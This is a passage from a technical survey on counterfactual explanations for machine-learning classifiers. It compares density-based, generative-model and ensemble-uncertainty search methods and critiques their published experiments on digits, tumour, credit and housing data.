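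An autoencoder trained on every class has the same weakness as overall density, since its error can be low for a counterfactual that doesn't resemble the target class. Van Looveren and Klaise show a handwritten 5 altered with this objective until the classifier labelled it a 3. It still looks like a 5, and the autoencoder reconstructs it as a clear 5. They also compared two autoencoders, one trained only on 3s and the other only on 5s. On this image, the error of the autoencoder trained on 3s was 1.81 times that of the one trained on 5s.

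Their remedy is to pull the search towards a *prototype* of another class:

1. Label a sample of training data with the classifier's own predictions.
2. In each class, find the $K$ examples whose latent codes are nearest to that of the factual, and average those codes. The average is the prototype.
3. Choose the nearest prototype of a different class.
4. Add to the objective the squared distance between the candidate's latent code and that prototype.

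Without an autoencoder, the $k$-th nearest training example of the other class serves as the prototype.

They tested the idea on 50 handwritten digits of each class, with three random starts per digit. The search without any data term took 13.1 seconds on average, and its counterfactuals had a mean error ratio of 1.56. The autoencoder penalty lowered the ratio to 1.36. The prototype term lowered it to 1.16 and cut the time to 3.1 seconds. No variant brought the average below 1.10, so by this measure the counterfactuals still resembled their original class slightly more than the new one. The prototype term did better on breast-cancer data with 30 features, cutting the ratio from 2.07 to 0.94. It also changed more features, which is reasonable here because the data record a mean and a worst value for each property of the cell nuclei, and if the worst radius rises, the mean should normally rise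 too.

### Searching inside a generative model

A penalty still lets the search visit unrealistic inputs. REVISE, the method of Joshi and colleagues, restricts the search to inputs that a generative model, a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), can produce. A VAE is an autoencoder trained so that decoding a randomly drawn latent code yields a realistic example. REVISE encodes the factual, changes the code by gradient steps, decodes it after each step, and stops when the classifier assigns the decoded input to the target class. The objective is the usual sum of prediction loss and distance, computed on the decoded input. It has no density term because the decoder is supposed to produce only plausible inputs.

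Joshi and colleagues tested REVISE on clients whom a classifier predicted would default on a credit card. For one client, an earlier method by Ustun and colleagues, which has no model of the data, recommended raising the latest monthly payment from 80 to 6,010 and changing marital status. REVISE, applied to a neural network, spread the change over several features. It cut the months overdue from 12 to 0.4 and the months of high spending from 6 to 1.9. But it set the latest bill at 2,060, which is impossible because it set the highest bill over six months at only 1,549. It also lowered the latest payment from 80 to 0, which is strange advice for someone at risk of default.

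Joshi and colleagues themselves point out the contradiction between the two bills. A maximum cannot be smaller than any of the values it is taken over, but a VAE learns only an approximate picture of the data, so it can break this exact rule. They suggest searching over the original features instead, where one can impose such rules, and using the data model only as a penalty.

### Paths through real records

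Another way to avoid invented profiles is to return only real ones. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) do this in *FACE*, and also require the path to the counterfactual to pass through dense regions. They give two reasons. A counterfactual may be close to a person but separated from them by a region with no data. And a borrower who follows advice into a sparse region, where predictions are uncertain, may get the loan and then default.

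FACE builds a network of training examples and links any two that are less than a chosen distance apart. The cost of a link is

$$w_{ij} = -\log \hat p\!\left(\frac{x_i + x_j}{2}\right)\cdot \lVert x_i - x_j\rVert,$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimated density at the midpoint, so a long step or a step through a sparse area costs more. The user can delete links that represent impossible changes, such as becoming younger. Every example with a high enough predicted probability of the target class and a high enough density is a possible destination, and a standard shortest-path algorithm finds the cheapest one to reach.

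FACE's results depend heavily on how it links data points. On two-dimensional toy data, Poyiadzi and colleagues found no counterfactual when they linked each point to 2 neighbours at most 0.25 away, a good one with 4 neighbours and a limit of 0.35, and a bad one with 10 neighbours and a limit of 0.80. They judged quality from plots and gave no numerical comparison with other methods. On handwritten digits, FACE produced two sequences of real images that led from a zero to an eight.

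The network also uses a lot of memory. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) reports that memory use in a common implementation grows with the square of the number of examples, so its experiments used only a fraction of the data. Discarding data leaves fewer paths and fewer possible counterfactuals. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) avoids this by learning the density first and then planning a continuous path over it, penalizing the path by the negative log-likelihood accumulated along it.

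Neither version shows that one person can move from (0, 0) to (3, −0.5). The bank's records describe different people, mostly at one time each, so a chain of similar applicants between those points would exist even if nobody had ever moved along it.

### Exact densities from normalising flows

A *normalising flow* is a generative model that can report the density of any input. It transforms a simple distribution, usually a bell curve, into the distribution of the data through a series of invertible steps $f_1, \ldots, f_K$. To find the density at $x$, one runs the steps backwards to the starting point $z$ and corrects for how much each step stretched or squeezed the space:

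$$\log p(x \mid y) = \log p(z) - \sum_{k} \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial z_{k-1}}\right|.$$

The value is exact for the flow, though the flow is only a fitted approximation to the data.

Wielopolski and colleagues train one flow for all classes, with the class as an extra input, and then search by gradient descent. They minimize the distance plus a large multiple of two penalties. One is positive only while the target class has a probability below about 0.5, and the other only while the density is below $\delta$. Once both penalties are zero, the search only has to reduce the distance. When they replaced the first penalty with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as confidence rises, the distance on law-school data rose from 0.23 to 0.60, and slightly fewer counterfactuals met the density condition.

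They compared six methods on seven data sets. With a logistic regression, at least 99% of the flow method's counterfactuals met the density condition on every data set. On the law-school data, the Wachter search met it 39% of the time and Artelt and Hammer's method 40%. The distances from the original inputs were 0.23 for the flow method, 0.35 for the Wachter search and 0.20 for Artelt and Hammer's method. On home-loan data with 23 features, Artelt and Hammer's method found no counterfactuals. The prototype method's counterfactuals were closer to the original inputs there than the flow method's (0.10 against 0.23), but met the density condition only 29% of the time.

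The 99% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the flow that guided the search was also used to judge the result. A separate measure, the local outlier factor, compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, and a normal point scores about 1. The flow method scored 1.03 on the law-school data but about 65 million on the home-loan data. Nearly every method scored badly on the home-loan data, but one that assembles counterfactuals from the values of existing records scored 1.10.

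For images, *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows* (Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues, 2026) fits the flow to an autoencoder's latent codes, because a flow fitted to raw pixels may learn local patterns instead of content. Its method, PLACE, adds $-\log p$ of the latent code to the loss. The paper compares PLACE with REVISE and CLARITY, which trains several classifiers in the latent space. On handwritten digits, PLACE's counterfactuals had the highest log density (−120.7, against −134.1 for CLARITY and −135.7 for REVISE) but were somewhat farther from the original images (15.97 against about 13.85).

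The results on photographs of faces, where the task was to add or remove a smile, went against the method's premise. The table includes FID, a standard measure of how far a set of generated images is from real ones (lower is better).

| Method | Log density under the flow | FID |
|---|---|---|
| REVISE | −1,909 | 443 |
| PLACE | −1,951 | 124 |
| CLARITY | −2,210 | 105 |

Lenkiewicz and colleagues use log density to measure plausibility, but the ranking by density is the exact reverse of the ranking by image quality. REVISE has the highest density and by far the worst images. With three methods, the reversal could be chance, but a high density under this flow still did not guarantee a realistic face.

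Flows also restrict the design of the network, since every step must be invertible and have a stretching factor that is easy to compute. *FlowCF* (2026) explains that a newer technique, *flow matching*, removes the need for invertible steps. Flow matching trains a network to predict the direction in which points should move to get from one distribution to another. *CounterFlow* (2026) approximates the density condition at the top of this section with a flow-matching generator for the target class. This makes the model more flexible but gives up the explicit check on $\delta$.

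### Density from a classifier with a noise class

Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, get a density estimate without a generative model. They scatter artificial points uniformly over a box that contains the data, label them "noise", and train a classifier to separate the real classes and the noise. Let $z_k$ be the classifier's score for class $k$ before the scores become probabilities. For a perfectly trained classifier, Bayes' rule gives

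$$z_k(x) - z_{\text{noise}}(x) = \log p(x \mid k) + \log\frac{P(k)}{P(\text{noise})} - \log p_{\text{noise}}(x).$$

The noise has the same density everywhere in the box, so the last two terms are constants, and the difference between the scores follows the log density of class $k$. The search for a counterfactual can then use the gradient of this difference.

The amount of noise controls how strict the method is. With too little, the edge of the data is poorly defined, and Tan and colleagues found that the search took shortcuts through sparse areas and produced adversarial examples. They also checked the density score against disagreement among classifiers, measured by the epistemic part of the entropy split. On census income data, disagreement rose sharply as the density score fell. On the home-loan data, disagreement went up and down as the score changed, though the points with the highest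 scores still had the least disagreement. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) combines the two signals by training a flow on the degree of agreement in an ensemble, so the search looks for points that are dense at every required level of agreement.

The method is harder to use with many features. Tan and colleagues suggest keeping only the most predictive ones, but warn that this can produce combinations of values that don't occur in nature. For example, a counterfactual might change the pH of a water sample when the search leaves out conductivity, which depends on pH.

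### Explaining the uncertainty itself

A model of the data can also help answer a different question, which is why a classifier is uncertain about an input. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, look for the smallest realistic change after which the model is certain. Their method, CLUE, searches the latent space of a VAE for the code $z$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{H}\bigl(y \mid \mu(z)\bigr) + d\bigl(\mu(z), x\bigr),$$

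where $\mu(z)$ is the decoded input and $\mathcal{H}$ is the uncertainty of a Bayesian neural network's prediction, such as its predictive entropy.

This formula has no target class. For a loan applicant at (1, 1), whose approval probability is 0.5, the points (0, 0) and (2, 2) are equally near. The model is equally certain at both, with a probability of 0.88 for denial at one and for approval at the other, so the formula could return either. A data scientist could learn from the result which features make the case borderline, but the applicant could not use it as advice.

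Testing such explanations is difficult because nobody knows the true uncertainty of a real input. Antorán and colleagues trained a generative model on real data and treated it as the true distribution. They drew artificial data from it, trained the Bayesian network and the VAE on those data, and generated explanations for inputs with uncertain predictions. They could then use the first model to check whether the uncertainty had really fallen or the search had only exploited a quirk of the network. They compared CLUE with a single step along the gradient of the uncertainty and with U-FIDO, which selects features to replace with typical values.

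The score combined the uncertainty removed with the distance moved, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1. On handwritten digits, CLUE scored 0.26 for epistemic and 0.27 for aleatoric uncertainty, compared with 0.38 and 0.50 for U-FIDO. On law-school data with only four features, U-FIDO did better, scoring 0.36 and 0.51 compared with CLUE's 0.52 and 0.64. CLUE had the best score outright in four of ten comparisons. When the score used closeness to the data instead of distance from the original input, CLUE was best outright in six and tied in a seventh. That version may favour CLUE, since the model used as ground truth was also a kind of VAE.

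They also ran a user study with machine-learning graduate students, ten for each method, who each answered 18 questions about law-school and criminal-recidivism data. Each question showed one case on which the model was uncertain and one on which it was certain, then asked whether the model would be certain on a third. Participants were right 82% of the time when CLUE had supplied the certain case, 62% when a person had picked it or it was random, and 53% with the gradient method. The gap is large for such a small study, although answers from the same participant are not independent. The study shows that CLUE helped people predict the model's uncertainty on these two data sets, which is a narrower skill than judging a decision.

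One input can have many such explanations. Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021), in *δ-CLUE*, restrict the search to a ball of radius $\delta$ around the input's latent code, start it from many places, and return a set of explanations. They tested radii from 0.5 to 3.5 on the 8 most uncertain digits in a standard test set. Larger balls gave explanations that were less uncertain, farther from the input and more varied. A small ball typically contained explanations from only one class, while a larger one could show that an ambiguous 7 is near both a clear 7 and a clear 9. With small balls, nearly all the explanations were on the surface, which means that the uncertainty was still falling when the limit stopped the search, so the choice of $\delta$ partly determines the explanation.

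### How errors in the extra model reach the answer

Antorán and colleagues also measured how CLUE performs with a low-capacity VAE, which produces blurred, simplified images. Passing uncertain digits through such a VAE, without any search, significantly lowered the predictive entropy. The explanation then highlighted whatever the VAE could not reproduce, which had little to do with why the network was uncertain. VAEs with more capacity gave explanations with smaller changes and equally low uncertainty. The impossible credit-card bills from REVISE are the same kind of error in tabular data. Researchers also disagree about whether such an answer still explains the classifier.

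The extra model is also least reliable for the people it has the least data about. Tan and colleagues note that very unequal class sizes and wrong labels can weaken their density estimate, and they recommend separately reporting results for rare cases and relevant subgroups.

Even a perfect density model would not show that the classifier is right. In the loan example with nine rejected applicants for every approved one, the point (2.09, −0.09) meets the density condition, and the classifier gives it a 50% chance of approval. But rejected applicants are common there too, and only 37% of people with that profile were approved. Requiring higher confidence from the classifier does not solve this. The highest approval probability in the circle around the approved cluster is 0.87, so a search for points inside the circle with a probability of at least 0.9 would return nothing.

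## Can the classifier's own confidence do the same job?

A separate density model takes work to build and maintain, and its errors affect the counterfactual. Schut and colleagues proposed searching with only the classifier, provided it is an ensemble or has some other way of estimating uncertainty. They assume that ensemble members agree near their training data and disagree elsewhere. If so, the data should also support any point that the whole ensemble confidently assigns to the target class.

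### How the density term disappears

Schut and colleagues thus let low epistemic uncertainty stand in for the density $p(x')$ in Bayes' rule. They begin with an objective much like that of Wachter and colleagues:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda \le \Lambda}\ \lambda\,\ell(f, x', y') + h(x').$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the target class's probability. The term $h$ replaces the distance and measures how hard the counterfactual is to interpret. They set $h$ to the predictive entropy, which covers both kinds of uncertainty.

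Their Proposition 1 then states that any $x'$ that minimises $\ell$ also minimises $h$. The proof is short. The loss can reach its lowest possible value, zero, only if the target class has probability 1. Every other class then has probability 0, so the entropy is also zero, and entropy cannot go lower. They conclude that $h$ is redundant and drop it, which leaves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \ell(f, x', y').$$

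This makes the search cheaper, since nobody has to tune $\Lambda$ or solve the problem again for each value of $\lambda$.

The proposition is correct, but it concerns an optimum that the search never reaches. A softmax output is always strictly between 0 and 1 (the proof assumes that every class has a probability above zero), so the loss can approach zero but never reach it. Short of that limit, a lower loss does not always mean lower entropy. For example, with three classes and the target listed first, probabilities of 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19 give a lower loss than 0.60, 0.40 and almost 0, but a higher entropy (0.93 nats against 0.67).

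With two classes, the loss and the entropy fall together only once the target class has a probability above 0.5. The rejected loan applicant has an approval probability of 0.12, which gives an entropy of 0.37. Any path to approval has to cross the decision boundary, where the entropy is 0.69, so minimising entropy alone could push her towards a more certain denial.

Dropping $h$ also removes the only term that represented $p(x')$. With a single classifier, the remaining objective is to raise the probability of the target class, as in an adversarial attack. If the resulting counterfactuals are realistic, that must be due to the ensemble, the training of its members or how the search moves and stops.

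The ensemble does help, in a way the proposition does not cover. The search minimises the average of the members' losses, which is different from the loss of their average prediction. Two members both gave candidate A a probability of 0.55, and they gave candidate B 0.99 and 0.11. The candidates have the same predictive entropy, but the average loss is 0.60 for A and 1.11 for B, so the search favours A. The search's gradient also depends mostly on the members that give the target class a low probability. With two classes, each member's gradient is weighted by the probability it gives the other class, so at B the member at 0.11 gets 89 times the weight of the member at 0.99.

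### What the confidence threshold ensures

The search stops when the ensemble's average probability for the target class, $\bar p$, reaches a threshold $\gamma$, which Schut and colleagues set to 0.99. They don't derive a bound on uncertainty from this, but one follows directly. With two classes, entropy falls steadily as the probability rises from 0.5 to 1, so for any $\gamma$ of at least 0.5,

$$\text{epistemic} \le \text{total} = H(\bar p) \le H(\gamma).$$

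At $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is 0.056 nats, out of a maximum of 0.693. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it is 0.325, and at $\gamma = 0.5$ it equals the maximum, so it doesn't constrain the entropy. With $K$ classes, entropy is highest when the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other classes, which adds $(1-\gamma)\ln(K-1)$ to the bound. For the ten handwritten digits, the bound at $\gamma = 0.99$ is 0.078 nats, out of a maximum of 2.303.

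The threshold also limits how low any one member's probability for the target class can be. If the probabilities from $M$ members average at least $\gamma$, none can be below $1 - M(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.5 for the 50 members in the digit experiments and 0.8 for the 20 members in the tabular experiments. Every member therefore assigns an accepted counterfactual to the target class.

These guarantees cover only searches that reach the threshold. The algorithm also stops after a maximum number of steps and then returns the point it has reached, unless the user sets it to report a failure.

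More importantly, the bound limits uncertainty only as that particular ensemble measures it. A single network that gives a point a probability of 0.99 also satisfies the bound, and its epistemic uncertainty is zero by definition because there are no other members to compare it with. Meeting the threshold is evidence that a point lies near the data only if points far from the data rarely meet it.

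### Changing one feature at a time

To keep the changes small, Schut and colleagues adapt an adversarial attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which alters the most influential feature at each step. Their version works as follows:

1. Start from the factual.
2. Compute the gradient of each member's loss with respect to the input features, and average these gradients over the ensemble. Call the result $g$.
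3. Among the features that have changed fewer than $n$ times, pick the feature $i$ for which $g_i$ is largest in absolute size.
4. Move that feature by a fixed step $\delta$ in the direction that lowers the loss, and clip the result to the permitted range: $x'_i \leftarrow \text{clip}\bigl(x'_i - \delta\,\text{sign}(g_i)\bigr)$.
5. Repeat until $\bar p$ reaches $\gamma$ or the steps run out.

The published pseudocode has a plus sign in step 4, which would raise the loss, and it selects the largest gradient without taking the absolute value. Both look like slips, since the text describes minimising the loss.

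The objective has no distance term. The counterfactual stays close to the factual only because the search starts there, changes one feature at a time and stops as early as possible. Users can lock features that a person cannot change, such as a house's location. The method needs the classifier's gradients, so it does not work when outsiders can only query the model.

For images with pixel values from 0 to 1, each step changes one pixel by 0.2. Each pixel can change up to five times, just enough to turn a black pixel white, so the limit for all 784 pixels is 3,920 steps.

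In the loan example, the search can satisfy every condition and still end up in the wrong place. Suppose the ensemble has two linear models, with log-odds of $x_1 + x_2 - 2$ and $0.9(x_1 + x_2) - 1.9$, and the search uses a step of 0.8 and at most five changes per feature. Both features always have the same gradient, so we assume ties go to income. The search raises income five times, to 4.0, and then time in the job four times, to 3.2. The average approval probability is 0.984 after eight steps and 0.992 after nine, so the search stops at (4.0, 3.2).

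The total uncertainty there is 0.046 nats, of which less than 0.001 is epistemic. But the point is 3.83 from the centre of the approved applicants, (3, −0.5), while the nearest counterfactual, (1, 1), is 2.50 from it. To follow the recommendation, an applicant would need an income four standard deviations above average and a very long time in the job, a combination nobody in the bank's records has.

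The outcome depends on which models are in the ensemble. Suppose the second member is instead the curved model from earlier, which fits the records about as well as the linear one. If the applicant raises both features equally, the average probability never gets above 0.86, so no point along that line meets the threshold. A search set to report failures would indicate that it found no counterfactual, which is more useful than returning (4.0, 3.2).

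### Experiments on digits, tumours and house prices

Schut and colleagues tested the method on classifiers that recognise handwritten digits (MNIST), label breast tumours as benign or malignant from measurements, and predict from local statistics whether a Boston suburb is above or below the median house price. Their ensembles were right on 98.5%, 96.9% and 86.3% of held-out cases respectively. They compared the method with JSMA and with Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method, generating counterfactuals for 100 test points with each of 10 random seeds.

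They scored realism with IM1, the ratio of reconstruction errors that Van Looveren and Klaise used. A score below 1 means the counterfactual looks more like its new class than its old one. They measured the size of the change as the sum of the absolute changes in all features.

| Data | Method | IM1 | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Ensemble search | 0.98 | 38.3 |
| | Prototypes | 1.12 | 47.7 |
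| | JSMA | 1.11 | 14.4 |
| Breast tumours | Ensemble search | 0.89 | 2.57 |
| | Prototypes | 2.81 | 1.27 |
| | JSMA | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| Boston housing | Ensemble search | 0.85 | 1.47 |
| | Prototypes | 2.55 | 0.73 |
| | JSMA | 1.50 | 0.72 |

The ensemble search has the best realism score on all three data sets and is the only method that scores below 1. On the digits, its changes are smaller than the prototype method's but nearly three times as large as JSMA's. On the other two data sets, its changes are about twice as large as those of either of the other methods. Such large changes are a considerable drawback if the counterfactual is meant as advice.

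The comparison with JSMA seems more informative than the one with prototypes. Van Looveren and Klaise reported a ratio of 0.94 for their method on the tumour data, about as good as the 0.89 here, but Schut and colleagues measured 2.81 with the published code. They looked for the cause and repeated the test with the original paper's 19 test points, but could not reproduce the earlier result. The large gap on tumours may reflect a problem with the rerun. The two methods also received differently scaled inputs on the tabular data, so the sizes of their changes may not be strictly comparable.

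On the digits, the prototype method scored no better than an adversarial attack that isn't designed to produce realistic images. Either the method did badly in this test, or IM1 is not very sensitive to how realistic an image looks to people. The images support the ensemble search more clearly than the 0.98 does. The search turned a 4 into a 9 by adding a stroke that closes the top, and a 0 into a 3 by adding a stroke in the middle and erasing parts of the sides. In clothing images, it split a dress into trousers. The new strokes were rougher than real handwriting because the search changes single pixels. Schut and colleagues also show cases where the result is poor.

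They then varied the ensemble's size and training method on the digits. The realism score improved as the ensemble grew to about 10 members and then levelled off, probably because the uncertainty estimates had stopped improving. The method therefore didn't need the 50 members used in the main experiment, at least on this data set.

The other variation was *adversarial training*, in which each member also trains on adversarial examples with their correct labels. The perturbations were large enough to fool an ordinary classifier 90% of the time without changing what the digit was. This training improved the realism score and made the counterfactuals change more of the image. Schut and colleagues suggest that it improves uncertainty estimates and also discourages the network from relying on patterns that look like noise to a person, so the gradient points to changes that people recognise. Both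 explanations are plausible, but the second has little to do with uncertainty, so part of the method's success may come from robustness that a single network might also achieve. Adversarial training also requires retraining the classifier, which may not be possible if it is already in use.

### When the uncertainty estimates are poor

The main objection to the method is that it can return adversarial-looking images when the classifier's uncertainty estimates are poor. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) show this in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*. They used a plain network trained on handwritten digits that had over 90% accuracy but no adversarial training and no means of estimating uncertainty, and asked for changes that would turn a 9 into a 7. The search of Wachter and colleagues returned an image almost identical to the original,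 and the Schut search returned one that, in their words, "looks like an adversarial example". The network gave both images a very high probability of being a 7. REVISE, which searches inside a generative model, produced a much more convincing digit.

This is not the method Schut and colleagues described, which requires a classifier with uncertainty estimates. They supported that requirement by testing classifiers on real tumour measurements and on random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The predictive entropy of a single network did not separate the two, while an adversarially trained ensemble of 50 separated them clearly. But the test added ensembling and adversarial training at the same time, and random numbers are easier to recognise as unfamiliar than a point found by a search that raised the ensemble's confidence at every step.

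Altmeyer and colleagues also ran the method on ensembles of five networks, so the reply does not account for all their evidence. They measured implausibility as the average distance from a counterfactual to a sample of training examples in the target class, and uncertainty with a penalty based on conformal prediction, which grows when the classifier cannot rule out other labels. Lower values are better on both measures.

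| Data | Method | Implausibility | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | Wachter search | 1.13 | 0.16 |
| | Schut search | 1.15 | 0.10 |
| | REVISE | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Consumer credit | Wachter search | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| | Schut search | 1.21 | 0.30 |
| | REVISE | 0.63 | 0.33 |

The Schut search lowered uncertainty, but its counterfactuals were no closer to real examples than those of the Wachter search, and on the credit data they were farther away. REVISE did much better on plausibility without lowering uncertainty. These results are consistent with the members of a small ensemble extrapolating in similar ways. The Schut search's one clear advantage was sparsity. On the housing data, it left 58% of the features unchanged, compared with about 1% for the Wachter search.

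The test departs from the original method in two ways. The ensembles had five members, fewer than the ten or so at which the gains levelled off, and Altmeyer and colleagues stopped every search when the gradient had nearly vanished instead of at a confidence threshold. This stopping rule is a reasonable way to compare the objectives on equal terms, but it removes the part of the method that bounds uncertainty. Deep ensembles usually have five members, so anyone who applies the method to an ensemble they already have may get similar results.

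Their results on handwritten digits are much weaker evidence, in either direction. Only 1% to 16% of the Schut counterfactuals were valid, depending on the network, compared with at least 99% for the Wachter search. The Schut search changed only about 1% of the pixels before it ended, far fewer than in the original experiments. For one network it had the best plausibility score of all the methods, but that score covered only its valid counterfactuals, about 10 of 1,000. Over all its counterfactuals, it did no better than the Wachter search.

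A closer replication by Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022), in *Clarity*, also had poor results. They used adversarial training and the same step of 0.2 on handwritten digits. When they tried to turn a 5 into a 1, the ensemble still gave the image a probability of about 0.00001 of being a 1 after 500 steps. With other pairs of digits, the search either failed or ended at an unrealistic image, though it sometimes worked when the original was close to the target class.

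They allowed far fewer steps than the 3,920 in the original, but this is probably not the whole explanation. An average change of 38.3 corresponds to about 190 full steps of 0.2, so 500 steps should be enough for a typical image. The choice of digits probably matters more. Schut and colleagues drew each target from a list of suitable classes for that digit, which left out difficult changes such as 6 to 2. Their average scores therefore describe the easier cases, but someone who wants to know why an image was not a 1 may need a difficult change.

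Theobald and colleagues think the problem comes from training classifiers directly on pixels. As Freiesleben also noted, images of different classes lie far apart in pixel space, so a classifier can put its boundary almost anywhere between them. Training also favors steep boundaries, so the probability stays close to 0 or 1 nearly everywhere and changes abruptly at the boundary. Where the probability is flat, the gradient gives a search little guidance. When the search does cross a boundary, the probability jumps to nearly 1 and the search stops, whether or not the image has become realistic.

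They also mapped the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty over a two-dimensional summary of the digits and found that the ensemble was overconfident in areas well beyond the test images. This contradicts the assumption that lets Schut and colleagues omit a density model. The evidence is limited to one map and a handful of images, and the researchers were proposing an alternative. However, it agrees with what Altmeyer and colleagues found on tabular data.

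The alternative, CLARITY, trains the ensemble on the latent codes of a variational autoencoder, where the empty regions between classes are much smaller. Its version of the 1 landed among real 1s. However, it classified only 96% of test digits correctly, against about 99% for classifiers trained on pixels. Adding a 50-member ensemble to REVISE, whose classifiers work on pixels, hardly improved the images. CLARITY also loses the main advantage of the Schut search, which needs no generative model, and it can explain only classifiers built in this way.

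A threshold at the end of the search also does not correct a poor starting point. Zhu and colleagues withhold explanations when epistemic uncertainty at the factual is high. They generated a counterfactual for the digit image with the highest such uncertainty in their test set, and the result made no sense as a digit. Their check can be combined with the Schut search, so a bank could examine the applicant's own profile before looking for a counterfactual.

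Schut and colleagues acknowledge that an ensemble takes more compute to train and run than a single network. They reply that other ways to estimate uncertainty, such as dropout, take less compute, and that applications where people need recourse usually need uncertainty estimates anyway. This reply holds if the ensemble is the model that makes the decisions. If a bank decides with one network and trains 20 more just to explain it, the extra networks are an auxiliary model too, and the counterfactual describes them as much as it describes the network that turned the applicant down.

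Some of the same researchers later tried to reduce the computation required. *DeDUCE* (Höltgen, Schut and colleagues, 2021) searches for counterfactuals for large image classifiers trained with spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each layer of a network can magnify differences between inputs. Its counterfactuals were much closer to the original images than those of earlier methods and took little computation to find, but they were only about as realistic.

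## What is gained by penalising the two kinds of uncertainty separately?

Schut and colleagues' search lowers total uncertainty without distinguishing its two sources, which need different corrections. Candidates A and B for the rejected loan applicant had the same total uncertainty. At A, where the ensemble members agreed on a borderline probability, the search should move deeper into the approval region. At B, where they disagreed, it should move towards applicants in the bank's records. Sokol and colleagues therefore argue for a separate limit on each kind of uncertainty.

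### Restating the properties as limits on uncertainty

Each of their definitions maximises the probability of the target class and adds one condition.

| Property | What it requires | Added condition |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | The counterfactual is close to real data | Epistemic uncertainty near zero at the point |
| Connectedness | A route that never crosses the decision boundary links it to a real example of the target class | Epistemic uncertainty near zero on average over a ball around the point |
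| Discriminativeness | People can tell it apart from similar cases in other classes | Aleatoric uncertainty near zero at the point |
| Robustness | It stays valid after realistic changes to the data and the model | Total uncertainty near zero on average over the ball |
| Feasibility | A path of realistic steps leads to it | Epistemic uncertainty near zero around every step |

The method averages epistemic uncertainty over a random sample of points from the ball, which contains all points within a chosen distance of the candidate. This favours a candidate in the middle of a well-understood region over one at the edge. The linear and curved loan models give exactly the same log-odds at (1, 1), where the bank's records stop, so the epistemic uncertainty there is zero. At (3, 3) it is 0.075 nats. A ball centred at (1, 1) that reaches past the records therefore has an average above zero, even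 though the uncertainty at its centre is zero. Sokol and colleagues suggest using the highest value in the ball instead of the average if the model tends to understate epistemic uncertainty.

Robustness depends on both kinds of uncertainty because new data can redraw the decision boundary where records are sparse and refine it where classes overlap. The ball around the counterfactual also allows for people who follow the advice only approximately.

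With more than two classes, discriminativeness can be defined in two ways that can disagree. One is to limit aleatoric uncertainty. Sokol and colleagues offer the alternative of minimising the probability of the runner-up class. Class probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have an entropy of 0.67 nats, while 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have an entropy of 0.95 nats, so a limit on aleatoric uncertainty favours the first set. Minimising the runner-up's probability favours the second.

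Similarity and sparsity still need a distance measure, because they depend on where the person starts, and uncertainty depends only on where a point lies. Sokol and colleagues tried to replace the distance by looking for points with nearly the maximum total uncertainty, since the nearest counterfactual lies on the decision boundary, where total uncertainty is highest. But every point on the boundary meets this condition. In the loan model, (1, 1) and (10, −8) both have an approval probability of 0.5, but the second is 12.8 units from the applicant. The condition also works against the search's main aim of raising the probability of the target class.

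### A search in two stages

To combine these conditions, the search maximises one of two expressions, depending on the current probability $p$ of the target class:

$$
\begin{cases}
\log p - \lambda_1 e^{EU_B} & \text{if } p < 0.5,\\[4pt]
\log p - \lambda_1 e^{EU_B} - \lambda_2 e^{AU_B} - \lambda_2\bigl(\lVert x-x'\rVert_1 + \lVert x-x'\rVert_2\bigr) & \text{if } p \ge 0.5.
\end{cases}
$$

$EU_B$ and $AU_B$ are the epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty of the sampled points in the ball around the candidate $x'$, and $x$ is the factual. The last term adds the sum of the absolute changes to the straight-line distance. The search stops when $p$ reaches a chosen value or the steps run out.

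While the target-class probability is below 0.5, the search moves towards the target class and avoids regions where the ensemble members disagree. It has to cross the decision boundary, where aleatoric uncertainty peaks, so penalising that uncertainty from the start could keep it from crossing. After it crosses, the aleatoric penalty pushes the counterfactual away from the overlap between classes, while the distance term pulls it back towards the factual. If the user sets the stopping probability at 0.5, this second stage never runs.

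The exponentials are there to stop the logarithm of a very low probability from dominating the early steps. They also make the method sensitive to the number of sampled points, because the algorithm adds up the points' uncertainties instead of averaging them. If each point has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.1, the exponential is 2.7 with 10 points and about 22,000 with 100, so anyone who changes the sample size must also retune $\lambda_1$.

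A second version has no distance term. In both stages, it rewards a high maximum aleatoric uncertainty in the ball, as a sign that the boundary is near. In the second stage, this reward conflicts with the penalty on the ball's aleatoric uncertainty.

Sokol and colleagues ran the method with and without the distance term on nine tabular data sets. They measured distance as half the average change per feature, after dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation. Adding the distance term reduced the median distance to the factual from 33.6 to 3.7, and the median distance to the nearest real example from 29.4 to 0.6. The second drop is partly because the factual is itself a real input, so a counterfactual close to it is usually close to the data as well. The distance term also lowered the typical target probability from 0.98 to 0.66, which leaves the counterfactual much nearer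 the boundary.

### How each property scored

They also tested every restated property by itself. The classifiers were ensembles of 20 networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 units, and the data included credit-risk, criminal-recidivism and breast-cancer records, from which they removed all features that were not continuous. For the main tests they trained the ensembles with DARE, a method that regularises the networks' weights to improve the uncertainty estimates. The medians over the nine data sets were:

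| Condition added to maximising the target probability | Distance from the factual | Distance to the nearest real example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 13.8 |
| Plausibility (epistemic, at the point) | 22.3 | 13.3 |
| Connectedness (epistemic, over the ball) | 22.3 | 13.6 |
| Discriminativeness (aleatoric, at the point) | 36.5 | 28.4 |
| Robustness (total, over the ball) | 35.9 | 31.7 |
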